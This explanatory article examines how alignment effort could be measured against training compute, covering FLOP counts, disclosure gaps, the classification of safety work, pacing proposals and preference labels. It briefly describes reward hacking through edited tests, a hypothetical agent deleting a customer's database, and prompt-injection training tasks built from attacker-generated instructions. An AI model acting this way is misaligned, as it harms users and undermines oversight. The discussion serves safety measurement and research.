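# Units for measuring alignment effort against training compute

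## Training compute as a yardstick, and what a matching unit would need

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOPs here means the total number of operations, not a machine's speed. The largest version of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, took somewhat under 10^24 FLOPs to train, and the largest known run since then took about six hundred times as many. Because the count works the same way for any neural network, analysts use it to compare models from different companies and years. The European Union has also written this measure into law.

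Alignment, meaning work to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, has no such number. Several groups would like one. A regulator that wants companies to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety (which includes alignment, misuse safeguards, monitoring and dangerous-capability testing) has to write the rule in some unit. Outsiders checking a company's pledge need to know what the company promised to count. Forecasters already extrapolate capability from compute and would like to know whether alignment work is growing at a similar rate.

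### Counting the FLOPs

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training the model reads a very large number of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions better. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the total arithmetic comes close to

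C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOPs, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, another 4N. The formula leaves out a term that depends on how much text the model reads at once, because that term is small for large models with fairly short inputs.

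Take the largest Llama 2 model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, give it 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, so

C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies covered by the EU's AI Act, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they reached in practice. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip for the same model. The Commission's worked example for that chip uses a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. With those values, Meta's hours come to 9.3 × 10^23 operations. The two estimates differ by about 11%, well inside the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

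### Why the unit caught on

FLOPs from training runs of any size, on any chips, can be added into one total. Outsiders can also estimate them without much help from the developer. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI's inputs, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The highest and lowest totals these ranges allow differ by a factor of more than four. That would be too imprecise in most fields, but it is a small difference on a chart that spans a factor of ten thousand.

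The third attraction is that compute predicts performance. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute cut loss by only about 11%. But the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could use it to estimate what a run would achieve before paying for it.

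The prediction holds only if the developer uses the compute well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as big and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, across a large range of tests, though both used the same compute budget. So even at its most reliable, training compute measured what a developer could achieve with the best methods then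 known.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says compute also appealed to regulators because they can quantify it, detect it and deny it to others, and because only a few firms make the chips. The AI Act accordingly uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs to identify models that may carry systemic risk.

The growth figure most people quote comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year and lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, as the largest known run. A safety team that doubled every year for five years would grow 32-fold while training compute grew about 3,000-fold, so the ratio of team size to compute would fall by a factor of nearly a hundred. The ratio would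 not show whether the team had become too small for its task.

### Where the yardstick has weakened

The formula requires N and D, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists compute among the major gaps. When these figures are missing, Epoch estimates compute from hardware evidence. Where that is missing too, it sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose compute it knows. This is a sensible way to fill a database, but the resulting estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores.

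Deciding what belongs in the count is harder. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Since then, developers have put much more compute into post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, and into preparatory work for both stages. Someone who applies C = 6ND to a published token count will usually miss all of the post-training and preparatory compute.

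Those who try to count the rest disagree about what to include. The European Commission includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards, unless the data are public. Epoch adds pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data. Generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Neither count includes the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model that a small, distilled model learns to imitate. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

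Some of the European Commission's other exclusions directly concern alignment. Providers need not count evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), on the grounds that purely diagnostic work does not make the model more capable. They also need not count the training of reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning and often carry human preferences into the main model. A company could use as much compute to test a model for dangerous behaviour as it used to train it without changing the model's official training compute.

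Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward, is hard to measure even when everyone agrees to include it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for this stage, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The Epoch and DeepMind article puts the share for the same model at one-fifth. These figures differ about fivefold for one of the better-documented models, which gives little reason for confidence in estimates for undocumented ones.

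The capability gained per FLOP also varies between stages of training. R1-Zero went from about 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI and its co-authors also compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to think. GPT-4o scored 48% on a graduate-level science test and o1-high scored 77%, and the extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI can be sure o1 was built from GPT-4o. Their best guess is that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that results also depend on the reinforcement learning recipe, because different recipes level off at different performance levels however much compute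 the developer adds.

Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal thresholds and finds that they all apply to training compute and none to inference compute, which is used to run a finished model. Yet a developer can trade one for the other. In the paper's example, a capability takes 10^26 training FLOPs if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps 10^24 if it can reason at length or sample many answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better but still imperfect proxy.

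Despite these problems, Epoch AI and its co-authors still defend training compute as a first filter, because developers roughly set it before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it allows comparison between organisations. They would use it to decide which models to examine more closely, and use other tests to determine what those models can do.

### Training compute, research compute and total compute

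A company can spend more on compute while using less of it to train its newest model. GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A model's training compute figure covers only the final run that produced it. Before that run, a company tests ideas at smaller scale, generates data, and trains models it never releases.

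People often use "compute" to mean any of three quantities. *Training compute* is the computing used to train a particular model. *Research compute* is all the computing a company uses for research and development, including experiments, data generation and training runs. *Total compute* also includes the computing used to serve customers and run internal tools. Epoch's figures for OpenAI in 2024 show how much the three differ. The last column is for a hypothetical safety programme that used $50 million of computing that year.

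| Quantity | OpenAI in 2024, estimated | Share taken by a $50 million safety programme |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 10% |
| Research compute | about $5 billion | 1% |
| Total compute | about $6.8 billion | 0.7% |

The safety share a company claims for the same programme can look respectable or negligible, depending on the denominator.

These figures are rough. The spending totals are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company was spreading part of its research costs over. The figures also exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings to make the same calculation for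 two much smaller Chinese companies and found a similar pattern. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

Denain and Wu caution that their dollar figures do not convert into FLOPs at a constant rate. Chips sit idle more during experiments, while people debug or wait for the next job, than during a carefully planned final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOPs than of the spending. Safety research consists largely of experiments, so its share of a company's GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour) may likewise be larger than its share of the company's FLOPs.

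The split also shifts from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving customers in 2024, then divided it about evenly in 2025. A safety programme that kept a constant share of research compute over those two years would have shrunk as a share of total compute, without anyone deciding to cut it.

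### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Training compute is an input measure because it records the resources a developer uses. An output measure records what those resources produce, and an outcome measure records the change they were meant to bring about. In red-teaming, the hours testers work are an input, the faults they report are an output, and the outcome is how much less often the model misbehaves after its developer has addressed those faults.

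People who care about capability can track an input, training compute, because scaling laws relate it to an outcome. Gopher and Chinchilla show that this relationship was always somewhat loose, but it held well enough over several orders of magnitude. Nobody has yet fitted a curve over a comparable range to an alignment input. Until someone does, a rise in hours or chips shows that a company is spending more, but concluding that its models are safer requires separate evidence.

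Counting outputs is also unreliable, because a team can raise the count by splitting one paper into two or writing a thousand easy tests instead of fifty hard ones. Outcomes are what people want to know, but they are hard to compare over time because the systems being tested keep changing. A 1% rate of misbehaviour is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a chatbot.

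### Five tests of a unit

A unit for alignment effort that could stand beside training compute would have to pass five tests.

1. *It can be added up.* A thousand FLOPs and another thousand make two thousand, whereas an hour with a virologist and an hour with a volunteer do not obviously make two hours of the same thing.
2. *It means the same across model generations.* A GPU-hour fails unless weighted, since Nvidia's H800 has about three times the peak speed of the older A100.
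3. *It is publicly observable.* Outsiders could work out Llama 2's training compute from two published numbers; they cannot do that for a model whose developer publishes neither.
4. *It can be attributed to alignment.* Hours spent testing whether a model deceives its users qualify easily, while hours spent making it follow instructions could go under alignment or under product development.
5. *It bears a known relation to safety.* The counterpart for capability is the finding that ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%.

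Training compute would not fully meet its own version of this list. It adds up very well, and a FLOP is the same unit from one generation to the next, though what a FLOP achieves has changed. Compute has become harder for the public to observe since the companies stopped publishing. Its relation to capability was once its greatest strength but now needs many qualifications. It would be unreasonable to reject an alignment measure for faults that people tolerate in training compute.

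A unit of alignment effort needs a rule for attribution, which a measure of training compute does not. Every FLOP in a training run counts toward the total, whatever its purpose. Measuring alignment effort requires deciding how much of the work was for alignment, and often there is no clean way to divide it. A single round of post-training can make a model better at mathematics and also teach it to refuse a request for help with a weapon.

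## Which work counts as alignment

A company reporting its alignment compute would have to decide how to classify reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) describes it as a single stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. The company could count all of this stage as alignment, count none of it, or try to split it. Developers now use so much compute for post-training that this choice could change the reported total more than a year of new alignment research would.

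### Alignment and its neighbours

Suppose a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks with little supervision, deletes a customer's database. The remedy depends on the cause. If the agent could tell that the customer would object but deleted the data because that was the quickest way to clear an error message, this is an *alignment* failure, since the model was able to do what its user intended but didn't.

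If a thief had taken over the customer's account and asked for the deletion, the agent did what its user wanted. Preventing such a deletion takes a *misuse safeguard*, such as a classifier, a model that screens requests for signs of harmful use. *Monitoring* means watching agents while they work and stopping harmful actions, whatever their cause. It might have saved the database in either case, but it would not have changed the agent's aims. If the agent confused two databases with similar names, the problem is *product reliability*, which any software firm would want to fix.

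Most companies report on safety as a whole, which excludes ordinary reliability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they use their compute, with a separate line for safeguard classifiers. In their invented example, capability research takes 64% of a company's compute, safeguard classifiers take 4%, and research that does little for capability takes another 4%. The company could report either 4% or 8% for safety. Neither figure would measure the compute it uses for alignment, since the classifiers detect misuse and the research could include work that doesn't affect the model's aims.

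Classifiers also run whenever customers use the product. If traffic doubled, the compute for screening it would roughly double, and the company's safety total would rise without any new safety research.

### Capability spillover

Alignment work can also make models more capable. *Capability spillover* is the gain in general capability that safety work produces as a side effect. The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* calls these gains "capabilities externalities" and advises researchers to choose work that speeds up safety more than it speeds up capability.

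*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a sense of how large spillover might be. In one projection, companies use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capability research. The group assumes, without having measured it, that the safety research advances capability as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability would. Safety research then supplies half of the projection's total capability effort, although only a fifth of its compute is in effect going to capability work. A modest rate of spillover therefore becomes important once safety research is much larger than capability research.

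Spillover can also affect whether it is wise to spend more on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that committing compute before the safety technology is known has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

The harm from a spillover depends on what would have happened without the work. If a safety team publishes a training method that a rival would have found two months later, the team has brought the capability forward by two months. Researchers who choose mixed projects often argue that the capability would have arrived soon anyway, and they are sometimes right. But the argument also suits people who already want to work on capability, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the team had chosen a different project.

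### Five hard cases

Counting the same work under a narrow rule and a broad one shows how much the total depends on the rule. The narrow rule used here includes work only if it aims at alignment and a developer interested purely in capability and sales would have little reason to do it. The broad rule includes any work that plausibly makes models safer, whatever else it achieves.

| Work | Counted under the narrow rule | Counted under the broad rule |
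|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Labels and training aimed at honesty or harmlessness | The whole stage |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Tools for detecting deception or hidden aims | All research on model internals |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Nothing | All of the testing |
| Fixing reward hacking | Research on whether cheating in training leads to other bad behaviour | Every repair to a reward or a training task |
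| Instruction-following | Nothing | All training that makes models do what users ask |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an alignment technique and became a routine step in building a chatbot. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. Someone comparing two answers may prefer one because it is correct, clear or harmless, so a single preference label can serve several purposes. The method made models both safer and more useful. Even harmlessness training has commercial value, since few businesses want a chatbot that insults their customers, so someone applying the narrow rule strictly might exclude it too.

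Interpretability research is hard to classify, even though understanding a model does not by itself change it. Working out how a network represents facts may help someone detect lies or help someone else design a better network, and often nobody knows which while the work is going on. A company that classified interpretability work by its effects might have to wait years to calculate this year's alignment effort.

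It is unclear whether dangerous-capability testing counts as alignment work. A test can show that a model can write working cyberattacks, but it doesn't change the model's aims. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) accordingly separates risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a development involves, from safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely. Testing can also have spillover, because testers who want to know the most a model can do must find ways to get its best performance, and those methods may also improve products.

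Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend, such as by editing a program's tests when the task was to repair the program. A model that does this is clearly misaligned. It is probably also a worse programmer, because training has reinforced cheating instead of skill. A company selling coding agents would fix this even if it had no interest in alignment, which is why little of the work on reward hacking counts as alignment under the narrow rule.

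The narrow rule counts only effort that commercial pressure would not produce anyway. Its oddest result is that it entirely excludes instruction-following, because that is much of what customers pay for. Getting a model to do what its users intend is very nearly the definition of alignment, so it is fair to object to this exclusion. The rule measures a useful quantity, but not the total effort that goes into making models behave as intended.

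### Defining capability work and counting the rest

A regulator could define capability work instead of alignment, then look at what remains. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take this approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a law or voluntary commitment to limit the compute that AI companies use to improve capability, which requires a standard definition of the activities covered.

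The definition is meant to meet three criteria. First, restricting the activities it lists should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject that option because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. So they exempt some work from the definition, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest dropping one or both of these exemptions if the definition proves too hard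 to apply.

They would also rather classify harmless work as capability work than miss something that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen's example shows why this caution is reasonable. If a company with those accounts relabelled one-sixteenth of its capability research, the research it reported as doing little for capability would double, from 4% of compute to 8%. For the same reason, Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even when the same work also improves safety.

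This is sensible for limiting capability research, but it measures alignment work poorly. Any safety work misclassified as capability research is left out of the alignment total. That would probably include most reinforcement learning from human feedback and most repairs for reward hacking, which are some of the work that most changes how models behave. The work not classed as capability research would also include product development and other work unrelated to alignment.

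Another of Westover and Sheffield's principles is that activities needing little compute are negligible. That holds for a limit on compute, but a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's conversations for signs of deception uses hardly any compute, so that work would barely show up in a count of alignment effort by compute.

### Replacing the judgment with a duty to publish

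The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research. The companies know far more about their work than the regulator does, and the group expects most research to mix the two. It therefore proposes that companies use a minimum share of their compute for safety research that they publish, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work.

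The rule depends on an incentive. Suppose a company discovers a training method that gets 10% more out of every chip. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, they can adopt the method too, and the company has paid for research that benefits everyone. A company trying to get ahead would therefore rather use the compute for its published research on something else. Outsiders could also see an obvious violation.

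This incentive is weaker for a company that cares more about absolute progress than about its lead. Such a company has to use the compute for published work of some kind. Publishing capability research removes the competitive advantage, but the company still has other reasons to do it, since a better training method would give it a better product to sell.

Requiring more openness makes the rule easier to enforce, but it may also make the research less useful. Researchers learn most about the newest models by working with the code and algorithms that produced them, and a company would not want to use those in experiments if it had to publish everything. It could experiment on older or simpler systems instead, but the results might not carry over to the models people are worried about.

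As a compromise, the group proposes starting with a minimum of about 5% of a company's compute for safety research. It considers this low enough that little would be lost if companies in effect spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask independent auditors to let them withhold more, case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was published. Once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the minimum would rise to about 25%. Companies would then also have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including private capability research.

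A publication rule still requires some judgment. An auditor deciding what a company may withhold has to recognise capability progress, and whoever decides when to raise the minimum has to judge how much progress of each kind the research has produced. The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that openly relies on judgment. Auditors would confirm that the compute had gone to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models, and the regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would be harder to run, but it would produce estimates of spillover, which a publication rule does not.

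Published safety compute would be a publicly observable unit of alignment effort, but it would mostly leave attribution unresolved. A company could get full credit for publishing something trivial and none for an important alignment project it kept secret.

### Going by stated purpose

The easiest method is to count whatever people say is alignment work, using team names, job titles or budget categories. One advantage of classifying work by its purpose rather than its effect is that a company can record the purpose when a project begins.

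Counting alignment work by team name gives a total that depends on how a company organises itself. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page for the team of that name, its researchers develop methods and data for training the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest, and also work on the ideal persona for the assistant. A separate group, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, stress-tests models to find the full extent of their capabilities. A count by team name would include the persona work and leave out the stress tests. Another company might put its persona work in the product department and its capability tests under alignment, and would get a different total for the same activities.

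Some published figures already rely on a company's own definition of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one such estimate, which covers a single week. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants outside auditors to check disclosures of this sort. Auditors could establish whether a company had followed its own definition, but figures from companies with different definitions would still not be comparable.

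Stated purpose is also hard to check from outside. Two teams could run the same experiment, one out of concern about deception and the other to improve a product, and a reader of their papers might not know which was which. Many researchers have both motives and could not say how much each one matters. Once a regulator or the public starts rewarding a high safety figure, managers will have a reason to describe borderline projects as safety work, which they can often do without saying anything false.

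### Whether the line exists

The online essay *Defining alignment research* calls the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research "fairly confused" and argues that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. A model can be more or less capable or aligned, but an experiment only has effects on later models, and these may differ from one model to the next. The essay does not abandon the idea of alignment research altogether, since it offers replacement definitions.

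A stronger sceptical argument is that nobody can say what share of a project served alignment until researchers have worked out how to align powerful systems, which they may never do. For example, a decade of interpretability work would count as alignment research if interpretability turned out to be essential, but mostly as capability research if it turned out to be a dead end that happened to inspire better network designs.

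Even with that knowledge, there might be no correct way to divide the cost. A farmer who keeps sheep for both wool and meat cannot work out how much of the feed went into the wool, because the same feed produced both. Accountants split such costs by convention, without claiming that the split is a fact.

TW123, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that arguments about the boundary between alignment and capability work are often misdirected. One side accuses AI companies of doing capability work while pretending to do alignment, and the other replies that good alignment research is impossible without capability gains. TW123 thinks people often want to know whether a particular researcher is a good person for doing the work. A measure of effort can leave that question open, but it needs a convention that different people would apply in the same way.

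The best reply to the sceptics is that a rough rule can still show a trend if it is applied consistently. Neither Westover and Sheffield nor Dean and Larsen claim to have found an exact boundary, and they don't need one for their purpose. Dean and Larsen think the precise definition matters little as long as companies cannot use exempt compute in ways that greatly advance capability. To measure growth in alignment work, however, a rule must capture about the same share of the work each time. Suppose the true amount doubles from 100 units to 200, and the rule captures 60% in both years. The recorded figures are 60 and 120, so the growth rate is correct even though both totals are too low. But if companies start to apply the label more generously and the rule captures 90% in the later year, the recorded figure rises from 60 to 180, and the work appears to have tripled.

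This kind of drift is likely even when everyone is honest, because the work itself changes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a research project and is now part of ordinary production, so a category that had always included it would have grown enormously as companies trained more chatbots. A fixed list of activities would help if someone recalculated the earlier years whenever the list changed. Publishing a narrow count and a broad count side by side would also help. If both doubled over the same period, the choice of boundary would hardly affect the trend. If the broad count tripled while the narrow one stayed flat, the growth would have come from work that companies had other reasons to do.

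## Human feedback labels

A *preference label* is a recorded judgment, by a person or a model, that one response is better than another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on these labels, and several developers have published how many they used. The number of labels is therefore an obvious candidate for a unit of alignment effort, and it was a reasonable one in 2022.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected labels for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker picked one of two responses and continued from it, so one conversation typically produced about four labels.

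### From labels to a reward model

People can't judge every response a model gives during training, so a reward model stands in for them and gives each response a score, r. To relate scores to choices, developers usually use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce high-scoring responses, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the main model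 on the labelled pairs.

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If p is the probability of one of the outcomes, the average information is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which equals one bit when p is 50% and only about half a bit when p is 88%. Disagreement between labellers reduces the useful information further. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller finds it independently, with the same probability. Each labeller would then be right about 84% of the time, and one label would carry about 0.36 bits about the right answer.

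Even a large set of labels holds little information compared with the text used in pre-training. The 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would fit in about 177 kilobytes at one bit each. Meta's annotators also rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, which raises the maximum to three bits per comparison.

### Published counts

The published figures count different things. Ouyang and colleagues report 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so OpenAI could have described the same data as anything from 198,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many responses the typical ranking covered. Counting pairs overstates the information because pairs from the same ranking overlap. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries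 at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate labels could carry. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

Anthropic's data had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, so people made more judgments than these totals include. Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmlessness labels with those of a model, which chose between responses by applying written principles. Anthropic combined 182,831 of the model's judgments with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

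Recent open releases vary even more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 human-annotated samples. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia used 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor. It constructed others so that the better response was known in advance, for example by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic prompt so that its response would be worse than a weaker model's. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million pairs, which its developers curated using human checking and model judges.

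*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes 200,000 pairs of responses that nobody judged. For each prompt, the developers took one response from a model with 32 billion parameters and another from a model with 0.6 billion, and recorded the larger model's response as the better one.

| Year | Data set or model | Published count | What decided which response was better | Source |
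|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (history) | InstructGPT | 33,000 prompts with 4 to 9 ranked responses each | About 40 contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 (history) | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues |
| 2022 (history) | Anthropic's constitutional models | 318,127 comparisons | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | *Constitutional AI* |
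| 2023 (history) | Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Human annotators | Touvron and colleagues |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3 | 40,476 comparisons | Human annotators, many of them specialists | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
| 2025 | SynPref-40M | 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated | Mostly models, with human guidance | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| 2025 | Nemotron-Cascade | 82,000 pairs | People for about 50,000; many of the rest constructed | *Nemotron-Cascade* |
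| 2025 | Olmo 3 Think | 200,000 pairs | The size of the model that wrote the response | *Olmo 3* |

The largest count of human labels in the table is from 2023. The companies that can afford the most human labelling now publish very little about it, so the table doesn't show that labelling has shrunk since then.

### Dividing labels by training compute

Llama 2 and Olmo 3 are easy to compare because they used similar amounts of training compute. The largest Llama 2 model used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its developers say it trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3, which trained on 36 trillion. With 6 trillion tokens, C = 6ND gives about 1.15 × 10^24 FLOPs before post-training.

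Llama 2 had about 1,690 labels for every 10^21 FLOPs, and Olmo 3 Think had about 174. By this measure, alignment effort per unit of compute fell by 90% in two and a half years. If only human judgments count, it fell to zero, since no person compared any of Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs. If Olmo 3's developers had instead used a reward model trained on Skywork's 40 million pairs, the ratio would have been about 35,000, or twenty times Llama 2's. These differences have almost nothing to do with how hard anyone worked on making the model behave well.

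Models can also generate labels during training that never enter a dataset. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge model compares every pair of responses that the model in training gives to a prompt. With the reinforcement learning batch size from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which was 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, this would take 15,360 judgments per step. After 93 steps, the judge would have made more comparisons than Meta's annotators made for Llama 2. But those comparisons would share the judge's blind spots, so they would be worth much less than the same number of separate human opinions.

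Automatic checkers reduce the number of human feedback labels needed. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning for the language model Mellum 2 used no human feedback, because a program could check the answer to every prompt. This stage had no reward model, so it needed no preference labels.

Some safety training now works this way too. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia built tasks in which an agent must read a document containing a hidden malicious instruction, such as a support ticket that tells it to change some data. Obeying the instruction requires a tool that the user's task doesn't need, so a program can detect a successful attack from the log of tool calls. An attacker model keeps rewriting the instruction until another model obeys it, and Nvidia keeps only the successful attacks. This is clearly safety work, but a count of preference labels would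 not include it.

### What changes between generations

About 20 crowdworkers accounted for some 80% of Anthropic's early label data at one stage. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of response pairs. Bai and colleagues did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

Newer data sets depend more on expertise. Specialists labelled the science, coding and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3, which together make up 54% of it. Labels from different suppliers may still not mean the same thing. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled the English-language and coding work, gave more strong verdicts, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual part, more often called a response only slightly better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the companies may have trained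 their annotators differently.

Labelling also gets harder as models improve. Touvron and colleagues tested their helpfulness reward model on pairs that annotators had already compared. It picked the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure. A better model gives fewer obviously bad responses, so more pairs are close. Old labels also lose value, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the main model starts to write differently, so Meta collected new ones every week.

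The cost of a human label depends heavily on how much the person has to read. The responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data averaged 88 tokens, and those in Meta's averaged 234. Olmo 3's responses during reinforcement learning averaged 14,628 tokens, including reasoning. Two responses of that length come to roughly 22,000 words, which would take about an hour and a half to read. A labeller who compared just the final answers would miss any deception or cheating that showed up only in the reasoning.

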